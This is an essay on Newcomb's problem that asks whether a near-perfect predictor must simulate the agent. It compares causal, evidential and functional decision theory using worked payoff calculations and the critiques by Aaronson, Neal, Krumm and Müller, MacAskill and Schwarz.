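Physicists can look for whichever summary works, whereas a predictor in Newcomb's game has to forecast the agent's choice. Suppose an agent runs rule 146 for 150 steps and takes one box if any block of three cells is still all black. The coarse rule predicts this agent perfectly because the choice depends only on the summary. If the choice instead depends on the colour of one particular cell, the coarse rule gives the answer only when that cell's block is black.

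### Close cases

One commenter on *Omega lies* said that you can see where a cannonball will land without simulating it. Another replied that you would need to know the ball's speed and the cannon's angle and elevation, plus the ball's shape and the weather for more accuracy. But Omega, the predictor, needs only a yes-or-no answer. A commenter compared this to predicting whether the ball will land east or west of where it started, which takes very little modelling.

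How much precision a yes-or-no prediction needs depends on how close the outcome is to the dividing line. Without air resistance, a ball fired over level ground at 100 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees lands about 1,019 metres away. A predictor asked whether it will pass a line at 500 metres can underestimate the speed by almost 30% and still be right. If the line is at 1,015 metres, underestimating the speed by 0.3% makes the prediction wrong. Another commenter gave the example of the colour of one pixel in a picture of the Mandelbrot set, a shape with an endlessly intricate edge. Near that edge, even a yes-or-no question needs a very detailed calculation.

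A beginner's chess match against a grandmaster, another example from that discussion, is like the line at 500 metres because the beginner is so far from winning. The commenter who thought Newcomb's game was harder to predict because people are more evenly split also said that a predictor's model has to resemble the agent more closely as the tolerable error shrinks.

The agent that adds up +1 and −1 marks shows how error and effort are related. In this example it has 1,001 marks, so the total is never 0, and each mark is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The predictor reads a random sample of the marks and forecasts the choice the agent would make from those marks alone. If those marks sum to 0, the predictor tosses a coin.

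| Marks read | Accuracy (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% |
| 101 | 60% |
| 501 | 75% |
| 901 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% |
| 1,001 | 100% |

A predictor that reads only one mark is accurate enough to exceed EDT's threshold of 50.05%. A predictor that reads all but one mark still gets 1.3% of its forecasts wrong, because the marks it has read are tied in 2.5% of games and the coin flip that breaks the tie is wrong half the time.

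The average of 90% for 901 marks also conceals large differences between agents:

| Agent's final total, ignoring its sign | Share of agents | Accuracy with 901 marks read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 25% | 68% |
| 11 to 19 | 22% | 91% |
| 21 to 29 | 18% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 34% | Over 99.9% |

Nearly four-fifths of the errors come from the quarter of agents whose decisions are closest. When an agent's total is exactly 1 or −1, the predictor is right only 54% of the time, even though it has read nine-tenths of what the agent considered. If only the closest quarter played, R would fall from 90% to 68% with the same prediction method.

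Now suppose that the agents have stronger opinions. For half of them, each mark has a 60% chance of being +1, and for the other half, a 60% chance of being −1. The typical total is then about +200 or −200, and a predictor that reads only 101 marks is right 98% of the time. The agents are still evenly split between one box and two, but this only stops a predictor from doing well by making the same forecast for everyone, as it could by forecasting that every beginner will lose to a grandmaster. Prediction is harder when more agents are close to choosing the other way.

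Nobody has measured how close real people come to this. If most of them are as attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem as Yudkowsky observed, a method that uses little computation might predict their choices with high accuracy. The remaining errors would come mostly from people whose choice a stray memory or a broken pencil could change, which is why Neal thinks a predictor could reach 99.99% accuracy only by simulating their thoughts.

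## Must a near-perfect prediction contain a copy of the agent?

Neal holds that predicting people almost perfectly would require simulating their thoughts. Aaronson gives a more general argument for a similar conclusion, that any reliable predictor must contain a copy of the player. He offers it as a way to take one box in Newcomb's problem without believing that the future affects the past.

### The "you-complete" argument

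Aaronson imagines a player whose mind wanders while deciding. The player remembers Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who complained about hidden candy bars. "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar" together have 27 letters. Because 27 is odd and opening only one box also seems odd, the player takes one box. To foresee this choice, a predictor has to know about the camp, the counsellor and the whim.

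The argument has five steps:

1. A player can make the choice depend on any fact about themselves, such as a memory or a feeling.
2. A reliable predictor foresees the choice, whatever the player makes it depend on.
3. The predictor could therefore predict anything else about the player as well.
4. Anything that can predict a person's behaviour this well is another instance of that person.
5. The predictor therefore contains another instance of the player.

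Aaronson calls the prediction problem "you-complete" because of step 3. In complexity theory, a problem is complete for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it, so that a method for solving it would solve them all. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) gives the example of a player who chooses according to whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an even or odd number of letters. Anyone who could predict that player's choice would also know whether the number is even or odd.

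Step 4 is a definition. When a commenter called Wolfgang objected that the argument assumes prediction requires complete emulation, Aaronson replied that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict your behaviour. By that definition, Gauss's formula counts as another instance of the loop that adds the numbers one by one, although it computes none of the loop's subtotals. So even if we accept all five steps, it doesn't follow that anything inside the predictor deliberates as the player does.

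Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, discusses the same view of the game in a section on the dangers of fantastic assumptions. In his 2026 paper, Neal says that simulating a player's thoughts may be beyond any possible technology, and he doesn't define a near-perfect prediction as one that contains a copy. Aaronson likewise treats it as an open scientific question whether an outsider could scan, copy and predict a human brain without destroying it.

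### An agent with a settled habit

The weak point is step 3. The translation works only if the person asking can decide what the player's choice will depend on. A predictor in Newcomb's game can't decide this and has to forecast the player's actual choice, whatever it depends on.

Suppose an agent has 1,024 yes-or-no memories and a whim, a number from 0 to 1,023. It takes one box if the memory with that number is a yes. Any memory could decide the choice, depending on the whim. But on any one occasion, a predictor that reads the whim (ten bits) and the corresponding memory (one bit) knows what the agent will do. The predictor learns nothing about the other 1,023 memories, so it can't predict anything else that depends on them.

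This predictor still follows the same steps as the agent's decision, but it doesn't need to if the agent has a settled habit. Suppose the agent's program has an entry for its usual choice in Newcomb's game. If the entry is blank, the agent decides by consulting its memories. If the entry is filled in, the agent still goes through its memories for an hour, but then acts on the entry. In this case the entry is "one box", and nothing in the program can change it. A predictor who has checked this in the code can be certain of the choice without following any of the hour's thoughts. The choice *could* have depended on any memory, as step 1 requires, but because the entry is filled in, it doesn't depend on any of them.

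Wolfgang similarly suggested that the predictor might only need to predict a small part of the player's brain. He later joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the player knew and accepted it. Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, objected that people have limited computing power and can't base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then narrowed his claim, saying that the predictor has to be able to predict the choice and whatever the choice might be sensitive to, and that it contains another instance of the player "at least at the specific moment" of choosing. If the choice is sensitive only to one entry, even this narrower claim gives no reason to expect a detailed copy.

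Real habits are less rigid. If a person departs from a habit in one game out of 100, a predictor that relies on the habit is 99% accurate. For 99.99% accuracy, the person can depart from it in only one game out of 10,000. Neal requires that players be free to reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes. He rejects the philosopher Spohn's view that thinking about the choice only reveals an opinion the player already had, because people sometimes reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. The case for thought simulation depends heavily on how often they would do so in this game, which is an empirical question.

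The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* defends a version of step 3 by considering players who try to be unpredictable. If a predictor couldn't follow some process inside the agent, the agent could defeat the predictor by using that process to choose. This is a good reason to think a predictor must follow such processes if it has to be reliable against every agent. But an agent who wants the million gains little by making itself hard to predict, so a predictor that meets only cooperative agents may never need to follow these processes.

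### Computational sourcehood

Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, ask more precisely whether a prediction has to reproduce what goes on inside the agent. They imagine a cook, John, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose physics is deterministic, a machine scans John and his apartment in the evening, and a computer locked in a safe works out what he will cook. The computer may not finish until after breakfast, but if nobody interferes, it gets the answer from the evening's data alone.

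Krumm and Müller ask whether the computation in the safe must contain something that corresponds to John's thoughts of his wife. They argue that if every successful prediction must contain such a counterpart, we can say that John is the source of his choice, provided that we identify him with these thoughts and feelings rather than with the matter in his brain. They call this property *computational sourcehood*. It is stronger than computational irreducibility, which is mainly about speed. A process with computational sourcehood can't be predicted by unrelated means even if the predictor has unlimited time.

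They conjecture that, for a large class of programs, any universal machine that runs one of them must, on most inputs, go through exact copies of that program's successive states in some encoding. A universal machine is one that can run any program from a description of it.

Textbook universal machines work this way. Hennie's, for example, keeps a copy of the program's tape. In each cycle, it identifies the program's current state and the symbol being read, finds the instruction that applies, and updates the copy. At the start of each cycle, a simple rule for reading the machine's tape gives the program's exact state.

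To cover other machines, Krumm and Müller need a general definition of simulation. They say that machine A simulates machine B if applying a permitted *read-out function* to A's states, skipping the intermediate steps, gives B's states in order. The difficulty is deciding which read-out functions to permit.

If the definition permits every computable read-out function, it counts far too many programs as simulations. Suppose a clock ignores its input and makes one mark on its tape at each step. A read-out function can count the marks, run program B for that many steps, and report B's state. By this definition, the clock simulates every program, although the read-out function does all the computation. Even limiting the function to a running time proportional to the length of its input doesn't help, because a tape with a million marks gives it time for a million steps.

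Permitting only simple functions excludes some real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that follows a program step by step but encrypts every part of the program's work tape that it isn't currently using. Calculating the key takes exponential time. The machine decrypts each symbol when it needs it, so it does run the program, but no simple function could read the program's whole state from the machine. Their argument is informal and rests on three stated assumptions.

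Krumm and Müller therefore propose that the read-out function should be *structure-preserving* rather than simple. Suppose the function reads the agent's state c from the simulator's state s. Then for every agent state c′ close to c, there must be a simulator state s′ close to s from which the function reads c′. For example, if a clerk were simulating the agent on paper and the agent's subtotal had been 6 instead of 5, the clerk's page would differ by one figure. The encrypting machine meets this standard, because flipping one bit of the program's work tape flips only one bit of the encrypted version. The clock fails it, because two states of a program can differ by a single bit while the matching clock states are enormously far apart, as Krumm and Müller show using a simple measure of distance.

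They have no general definition of "close", and they doubt that counting the symbols that differ is the best measure. The conjecture remains unproved.

Even if the conjecture is true, it may not apply to a given agent. Krumm and Müller point out that one can build exceptions into a universal machine. In their example, a program calculates a huge prime number and then outputs nothing. A universal machine could recognise this program's code and stop at once, while simulating all other programs as usual. One could add the same kind of exception for any agent whose function has another algorithm. The conjecture can therefore cover an agent only if every program that computes the agent's function goes through the agent's states on most inputs. It doesn't cover the loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, because Gauss's formula gives the same results. Nor does it cover the agent that adds up 1,000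 marks, because sorting the marks gives the same choice. Nobody knows whether it would cover a human being.

### Lookup tables and recordings

In a comment on Solvent's post, asr guessed that anything that predicts an arbitrary program must have states equivalent to the program's and be "effectively isomorphic" to it. This resembles Krumm and Müller's computational sourcehood, but asr was discussing arbitrary programs and expected the prediction to take as much computing as the program itself. Krumm and Müller make their claim only for a large class of programs and most inputs, but they extend it to predictions of any speed. The clock example also shows that asr's word "effectively" is risky, because if we allow enough interpretation, we can call anything isomorphic to anything.

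A *lookup table* lists an agent's output for every input. For a version of the mark-adding agent with only ten marks, the table has 1,024 rows. A predictor that finds the row for the agent's actual list and reads off the choice is right every time and never produces a subtotal. Someone could work out the subtotals from the list in that row, but only by adding the marks, so they would be doing the agent's computation themselves, like the read-out function for the clock.

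Someone still has to fill in the table. If they run the agent on all 1,024 lists, the predictor contains no copy of the agent when it makes its forecast, but it relies on copies that ran earlier. One of those copies made the choice that now determines what goes in the box. If they fill in the table by sorting each list instead, no copy of the agent ever runs. To tell whether a prediction depended on a copy, we therefore have to look at both how the predictor got its information and how it used it.

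The table doesn't refute asr's guess about arbitrary programs, because a program that accepts inputs of any length would need an infinite table. Tables also quickly become impractical. A table for 1,000 marks would need about 10^301 rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the table shows that a predictor can match everything an agent would do in a limited set of situations without being isomorphic to it.

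A recording, by contrast, can match an agent's run at every step without computing anything. The LessWrong post *consciousness of simulations and uploads a reductio* describes an electronic brain whose operators log every change of state in its artificial neurons, then use the log to build a second brain. Suppose the second brain's neurons simply replay the log. They go through all the original states in order, but changing the input would not change the replay. Such a recording can't be the original source of a prediction, because the first brain has to run before there is a log.

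### If there is a copy

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that if the predictor simulates the agent, even CDT recommends taking one box. A comment on the post describes the order of events. The predictor scans the real player and runs a simulated player, who faces simulated boxes and is told that the prediction has already been made. After the simulated player chooses, the predictor fills the real box accordingly, and then the real player chooses.

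The simulated player's choice causes the real box to be full or empty, so nothing goes backwards in time. The real player's choice has no effect on the box, but neither player can tell which one they are. Aaronson points out that pinching yourself doesn't help, because your simulated double does the same.

Let c be the agent's *credence*, or degree of belief, that it is the simulated player. Suppose that it cares only about the real player's money. We can then compare taking one box with taking both:

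- If the agent is the simulated player, taking one box instead of both gains the real player $1,000,000. This holds whichever choice the real player makes, since either choice includes the opaque box.
- If the agent is the real player, taking one box instead of both loses $1,000.

CDT therefore recommends one box when

c × 1,000,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000.

Dividing both sides by 1,000 gives 1,000c > 1 − c, so c must be greater than 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

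If there is one simulation and the agent has no evidence about which player it is, a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation seems reasonable. The post uses this figure and also assumes the agent gives even odds to the other player's choice and to the contents of the box. Taking one box is then worth $750,250, and taking both is worth $250,750. The $499,500 difference would be the same with other odds for the choice and the contents, because those odds affect both options equally.

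Some commenters thought that an agent who reasons like this has abandoned CDT, because its real choice is linked to an earlier event. Another commenter replied that we can treat the two players as different people making separate decisions, and that not knowing which person you are is ordinary uncertainty, which CDT can handle. For example, you might know from family stories that you are descended from a famous person without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

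The calculation also works if the predictor simulates one agent and uses the result for a million players with identical programs and inputs. Each of them should think there is only about a one in a million chance of being the simulation. But the simulated player's choice determines what goes into a million boxes, so for an agent who cares equally about all the real players, the lower probability and the larger effect cancel out.

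The assumption that the agent cares about the real player's money is easier to question. Aaronson takes it as part of the problem, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that it may be where the argument fails. Under CDT, an agent who cares only about the money in front of it should take both boxes, because even if it is the simulated player, its choice affects the real box but not the simulated one it is about to open. But the agent needs to care only a little about the real player for CDT to recommend one box. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/2 that it is the simulated player, and values its own money fully in either case, including an extra simulated $1,000. CDT then recommends one box if the agent values each of the real player's dollars at more than a fifth of a cent.

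### More than one simulation

A predictor whose simulations are somewhat unreliable might run several and go by the majority. This changes the argument, because a simulated player's choice now affects the prediction only if the others are tied.

With three simulations, the agent is three times as likely to be a simulated player as the real one. If it is simulated, its choice decides the forecast only if the other two simulations disagree. CDT therefore recommends one box if

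3 × (chance that the other two disagree) × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means that the chance must be above 1 in 3,000. If each simulation has a 1% chance of getting the player's choice wrong, the other two disagree about 2% of the time, and CDT still recommends one box. But if the simulations are exact, they never disagree. An agent who treats the other players' choices as fixed then concludes that its own can't affect the box, so it takes both. All the simulated players reason in the same way, and the box is empty. Under CDT, the simulation argument can therefore fail even when the predictor is full of perfect copies, if no single copy's choice makes a difference.

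The same calculation helps to explain why, as Neal notes, a player can gain by randomising against several unreliable simulations. In the earlier case of 101 simulations, if the player always takes one box, the majority is almost certain to do the same, so the player could safely take both boxes now and then. The best strategy is to take one box about 70% of the time, which wins about $1,000,287 on average. Each simulation then has about a 1 in 101,000 chance of deciding the majority, and so whether the player gets the million. Added up across the 101 simulations, that chance is worth $1,000 on average, exactly what the real player gains by taking both boxes. An agent who doesn't know whether it is the real player or a simulation therefore has no reason under CDT to depart from this strategy.

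### Whether you could be the copy

The simulation argument applies only to an agent that might, for all it knows, be the copy. Neal relies here on *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's processes are organised, not what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a simulation of someone's thoughts is conscious, and its experience is indistinguishable from a real person's.

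Kilobug went further, claiming that any algorithm that always gives the same outputs as you has your consciousness. A lookup table is a hard case for this claim. An impossibly large table of everything you would say and do in every situation would give all your outputs, but using it would only involve finding the right row. Kilobug's claim implies that this table has your consciousness, whereas a functionalist can deny that it is conscious, because nothing in it is organised like your thoughts.

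The anonymous commenter replies that the predictor needs only one bit of output. This does not address the question, because kilobug's claim covers only algorithms that reproduce everything a person would do.

Someone who rejects functionalism might think, "Simulations have no experiences and I do, so I am the real player and should take both boxes." But an accurate simulation of this person reasons the same way and also takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the real player gets only $1,000, even if they are right about consciousness.

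Suppose the predictor uses a less detailed copy, which simulates only the part of a person that weighs the two options and has no memory of that morning's breakfast. A player who remembers breakfast then knows that they are not the simulation. If they let this affect their choice, the predictor has to include the memory to stay accurate. This gives Aaronson's argument some support, because a player who checks many such details before choosing makes the choice depend on all of them. But a player who never checks can be predicted from a much cruder model, even though they could have ruled out being that model by checking.

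### Predictors without a copy

If the predictor uses a certified shortcut and nobody ran the agent to find it, there is no simulated player. An agent who knows this has credence 0 that it is simulated. Its choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000, even if the predictor is never wrong.

An agent who doesn't know the predictor's method has to consider the probability c that it is a simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, runs one simulation if it lands tails, and uses a shortcut if it lands heads. The agent could give tails a probability of 1/2 and, given tails, an even chance of being the simulated player, which makes c equal to 1/4. Or it could treat three positions as equally likely (the real player after heads, the real player after tails, and the simulated player after tails), which makes c equal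 to 1/3. Neal defends the second method in the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, where a coin toss determines whether someone experiences the same situation once or twice.

If the probability of a simulation is q instead of 1/2, the first method gives c = q/2 and the second gives c = q/(1 + q). Then c is above 1/1001 when q is above 2/1001 by the first method, or above 1/1000 by the second. So even an agent who is 99% sure that the predictor uses a shortcut should take one box under CDT, if it cares about the real player's money, because the remaining 1% is at least five times either threshold.

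Agents who follow this reasoning take one box and win $1,000,000 if they know that the predictor ran a single simulation. If they know that it used an equally accurate shortcut, they take both boxes, the predictor predicts this, and they win $1,000.

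## Is there still a reason to take one box if the predictor used a shortcut?

Under CDT, an agent that knows the predictor used a certified shortcut has no reason to take one box. Under EDT it does, because its choice is still evidence of what the boxes contain, whatever method the predictor used. If the shortcut is never wrong, an agent that takes one box is certain to get $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both is certain to get $1,000. But under EDT, people in the smoking lesion problem should also give up smoking, which is harmless there, because it is a sign of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a reason to take one box that isn't also a reason to give up smoking.

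### Logical dependence

The argument starts from two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees the number on one display can be almost sure what the other shows. The common origins of calculators on Earth might explain this, but it would be equally true if aliens on the other side of the universe had discovered arithmetic independently and built the second calculator. The calculators can also have different designs, because logical dependence requires only that both compute the same function.

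Things that match by coincidence don't depend on each other in this way. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence does count, as a special case. If a scribe writes down whatever the Paris calculator shows, her note depends on the sum both causally and logically.

The loop and Gauss's formula are related in the same way as the calculators. Neither result causes the other, but the proof by induction guarantees that they agree.

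With a certified shortcut, the agent's run corresponds to the loop and the predictor's calculation to the formula. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output of its decision function. If the output were "one box", the shortcut would give the same output, the opaque box would be full, and the agent would get $1,000,000. If the output were "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and the agent would get $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box. It never considers taking both boxes and finding the million, the possibility that makes two-boxing attractive under CDT.

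Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the agent has, in effect, a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. This describes a simulation well, but a shortcut may work very differently from the agent. The predictor needs only the last two digits of n, for example, to predict the agent that takes one box when the sum from 1 to n is even. The calculators are a better comparison, since they can reach the same answer in different ways. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, likewise define the dependence by the function. They treat everything that implements the function as giving the same result, even in imagined cases where that result differs from the actual one.

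Causal reasoning alone also distinguishes a predictor from a lesion. Before the predictor starts work, we offer a CDT agent a binding commitment to take one box. It accepts, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill the box. It would refuse a commitment not to smoke, because not smoking doesn't prevent the cancer. The agent accepts the one-box commitment whether the predictor will simulate it or read its code and look for a shortcut, since the commitment changes the code. It would refuse if the predictor went only by nationality, which the commitment doesn't change.

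Even under CDT, an agent has reason to become a one-boxer before a predictor analyses its code. The disagreement is about an agent that made no commitment and now faces boxes that the predictor has already filled. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had committed. A causal decision theorist can answer that taking one box now doesn't cause the box to be full, as an earlier commitment would have. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post from July 2026, says the two sides have reached an impasse and suggests reading theories like FDT as theories of commitment.

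### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, designed a program that reasons about its own possible outputs, which he described in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, extended the idea to a predictor that uses a different program from the agent's. We can write this version of Newcomb's game as a program called *world*, whose output is the agent's payoff:

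```
If shortcut outputs "one box", put 1,000,000 in the opaque box.
Otherwise, leave the opaque box empty.
If agent outputs "one box", pay what is in the opaque box.
Otherwise, pay what is in the opaque box plus 1,000.
```

The agent has the code of all three programs, including its own. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent outputs A, then world pays U". When the search ends, it picks the statement with the highest payoff and outputs the corresponding A. In this game it can reason as follows:

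1. The certificate proves that agent and shortcut have the same output.
2. If agent outputs "one box", then by line 1 so does shortcut. The opaque box is full, and world pays 1,000,000.
3. If agent outputs "both boxes", then by line 1 so does shortcut. The opaque box is empty, and world pays 1,000.

The agent proves that the forecast depends on its choice, and it outputs "one box". The forecast matters as much as the line where the agent's own name appears, and Nesov points out that we would misunderstand the game if we assumed the agent controls only that line.

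Line 1 is essential, and a correct forecast alone can't replace it. Suppose the predictor uses a card that always reads "both boxes". The agent can prove that taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes both. The card is right, and anyone can prove this by running the agent and comparing its choice with the card. But the agent has no reason to think the card would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. By contrast, the certificate's proof that the two outputs agree doesn't require computing them first.

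Line 3 of this reasoning begins with a false premise, because the agent takes one box. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if agent outputs 'both boxes', then world pays a billion" is also true. If the agent found a proof of that statement, it would take both boxes in the hope of getting a billion.

But taking both boxes would make the premise true, and world would then pay only $1,000, so the statement would be false. A proof system that proves only true statements therefore can't contain such a proof within the agent's search limit. The agent can reason safely from false premises because it acts on the best conclusion it finds, which makes that conclusion's premise true. So the agent also can't both check the certificate and run the shortcut within its limit. If it could, it would know its own choice and could derive the billion-dollar payoff. The programs must therefore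 have suitably unequal resources.

### What if the loop gave 5051?

A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. When an FDT agent that will take one box considers what would happen if its function gave "both boxes", it is supposing something mathematically impossible. The same difficulty arises if we ask what Gauss's formula would give if the loop gave 5051. There are at least three possible answers:

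- It would give 5051, because the loop and the formula always agree.
- It would give 5050, because half of 100 × 101 is 5050 whatever the loop does.
- It would give any number at all. If the formula also gave 5051, then 10,100 would equal 10,102, so 0 would equal 2, and from that we can prove anything.

FDT needs the first answer to recommend one box. Under the second, an agent that imagines switching to both boxes also imagines the forecast staying the same, so it takes both boxes, as it would under CDT.

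This problem is more serious for shortcuts than for simulations. If the predictor goes through the same steps as the agent, it is natural to imagine that a change in one calculation would also occur in the other. A shortcut takes different steps, and only a theorem connects it to the agent. Once we suppose that one piece of mathematics is false, we need a reason to keep that theorem true rather than the shortcut's arithmetic.

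The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, writes that we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions. In proofs by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption. By that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million, and even a round square. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that the laws of nature rely on mathematics, so a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might contain no atoms and nothing of value.

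Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about the twin prime conjecture, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison helps when the answer is still unknown. Before anyone has finished the loop, it makes sense to say that if the loop gives 5051, the formula will too. An agent that is still deliberating is in a similar position, because it doesn't yet know its own output. But the comparison doesn't help someone who already knows that the answer is 5050 work out what to imagine when supposing it is 5051.

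Schwarz also argues that an agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because it would be certain of basic arithmetic but not of something that follows from it. Abram Demski, a researcher who replied under MacAskill's post, pointed to *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything that follows from what one knows. This is a good reply to the worry about coherence, but Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output in one problem should change the agent's outputs in other problems, and logical induction doesn't settle that. If it should, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

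Schwarz asks why the agent can't suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes, which is possible for some agents. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor analyses the function the agent really has, so the agent would still have to imagine that analysis giving a different result.

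Their objection seems less serious if we imagine that the agent had different code from the start. The predictor would then have read that code and found a different answer, and we wouldn't have to suppose that any mathematics is false. But this is only a reason to have one-boxing code, which a causal decision theorist can accept. MacAskill favours evaluating agents and acts separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, he thinks defecting can be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates.

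### The foreign calculator

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" there too, the foreign calculator gives the negative of each answer and runs a different algorithm from ours. If it means "positive" there, both calculators run the same algorithm. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases, so it seems FDT's advice could depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read the symbols.

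One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, which is all that matters. If the agent outputs "one box" and a simulation outputs "une boîte", we can treat these outputs as the same because the difference doesn't affect the game, just as we ignore how much power each computer uses. In Newcomb's game, a symbol's meaning also depends partly on what the predictor does with it. If the predictor fills the opaque box whenever a minus sign appears, the minus sign means that it predicts one-boxing. This seems to answer the calculator case well.

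A harder version of the objection is that most accounts of physical computation match physical states to a program's states, and there may be many ways to do this. MacAskill worries that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, in which case an FDT agent imagining a different choice would have to imagine a different economy too. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this, and calls it one of the main obstacles. But he thinks anyone who explains minds as computations needs such an account anyway.

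Krumm and Müller's structure-preserving read-out functions don't help here, because they would also exclude shortcuts, which don't go through the agent's states. To cover shortcuts, FDT has to compare outputs, and with only two possible outputs there will be many accidental matches. One way to exclude these, based on the proof-searching agent, is to count a match only if it can be proved without first working out the agent's choice. This excludes the card that reads "both boxes", and it would exclude an economy that matches by accident. But the test only handles clear cases and isn't a full definition.

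### Bombs and blackmail

In MacAskill's best-known counterexample, you must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that you would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left the left-hand box empty. It predicted your choice by simulating you, and its predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You can see the bomb, along with a note explaining that the predictor expected you to take the right-hand box.

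Under FDT, you should take the left-hand box and burn to death. If your function's output were "left", the simulation's would almost certainly have been "left" too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that someone who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best outcome.

Demski replies that this is like criticising a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. Before anyone has read the note, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that a policy of taking the left-hand box will do better. Another commenter argues that you should take the left-hand box if the predictor simulates you reading the note, because you are then almost certainly the simulation. But if it didn't simulate you and you know that it predicted "right", the commenter says you should take the right-hand box. So if the predictor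 used a shortcut, this commenter's reason for taking the left-hand box would no longer apply, but Demski's still would.

MacAskill's principle doesn't directly apply to the usual Newcomb game, in which the agent can't see into the opaque box. Someone can think that FDT gives terrible advice about the bomb and still take one box when the predictor used a shortcut.

Schwarz makes a similar objection with blackmail. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this kind of advice "insane", because once you are being blackmailed, you can no longer choose not to be. A commenter answered that if the blackmailer always predicts correctly, people who would refuse never face this choice. Schwarz replied that he meant a blackmailer who is very reliable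 but sometimes wrong.

The two sides measure success differently. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to judge a theory by its results in each decision problem, however the problem arose. CDT agents usually win by that test. In Newcomb's game, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers who face the same box contents. Demski compares expected payoffs calculated before the prediction, and one-boxers have the higher expected payoff. Both comparisons come out the same whether the predictor uses a shortcut or a simulation.

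Schwarz also gives a case of logical dependence with no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and a much worse life than a CDT agent in his position.

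A commenter argued that the story is impossible because it needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. That objection fails if the man only thinks it likely that his father used FDT, as Schwarz intended. A defender could apply Demski's measure, under which the man gets the life he would have preferred before knowing that he existed. But that seems an odd reason for someone who already exists to accept misery he can avoid.

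### When the shortcut is only usually right

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if the predictor makes mistakes, the dependence between its prediction and the agent's choice is "weakened, but not eliminated". Similarly, a cosmic ray might disrupt one of two calculators doing the same calculation, but we could still learn a lot about one's display from the other's. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

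The accuracy alone doesn't tell us how strong the dependence is. Let D be the probability that the opaque box is full, supposing that the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full, supposing that the agent takes both. Taking one box is better when

D × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

so D must be above 0.001. Under EDT, D is R₁ + R₂ − 1, which gives the earlier threshold of 1.001 for R₁ + R₂. Under FDT, D includes only the difference that comes from logical dependence.

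For example, suppose a shortcut is certified for 40% of the situations an agent might face. In the other 60%, the predictor uses a fixed forecast that is right nine times out of ten. If the agent doesn't know which kind of situation it is in, D is 0.4 under FDT, because the fixed forecasts would be the same whatever the agent's output was. Taking one box is then worth $400,000 − $1,000 = $399,000 more than taking both. Taking one box would still be better if the shortcut were certified for only 0.2% of situations. But if the predictor used fixed forecasts in every situation, D would be 0, however accurate the forecasts were.

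MacAskill argues against FDT using a predictor that relies on a shortcut. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, so the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, although the usual reasons for one-boxing don't seem to depend on how the predictor works. Some commenters thought two-boxing was correct, because taking one box won't make the predictor treat an English player as Scottish. Demski suggests calling such cases evidential Newcomb problems, as opposed to functional ones, and accepting that FDT may recommend two-boxing in them.

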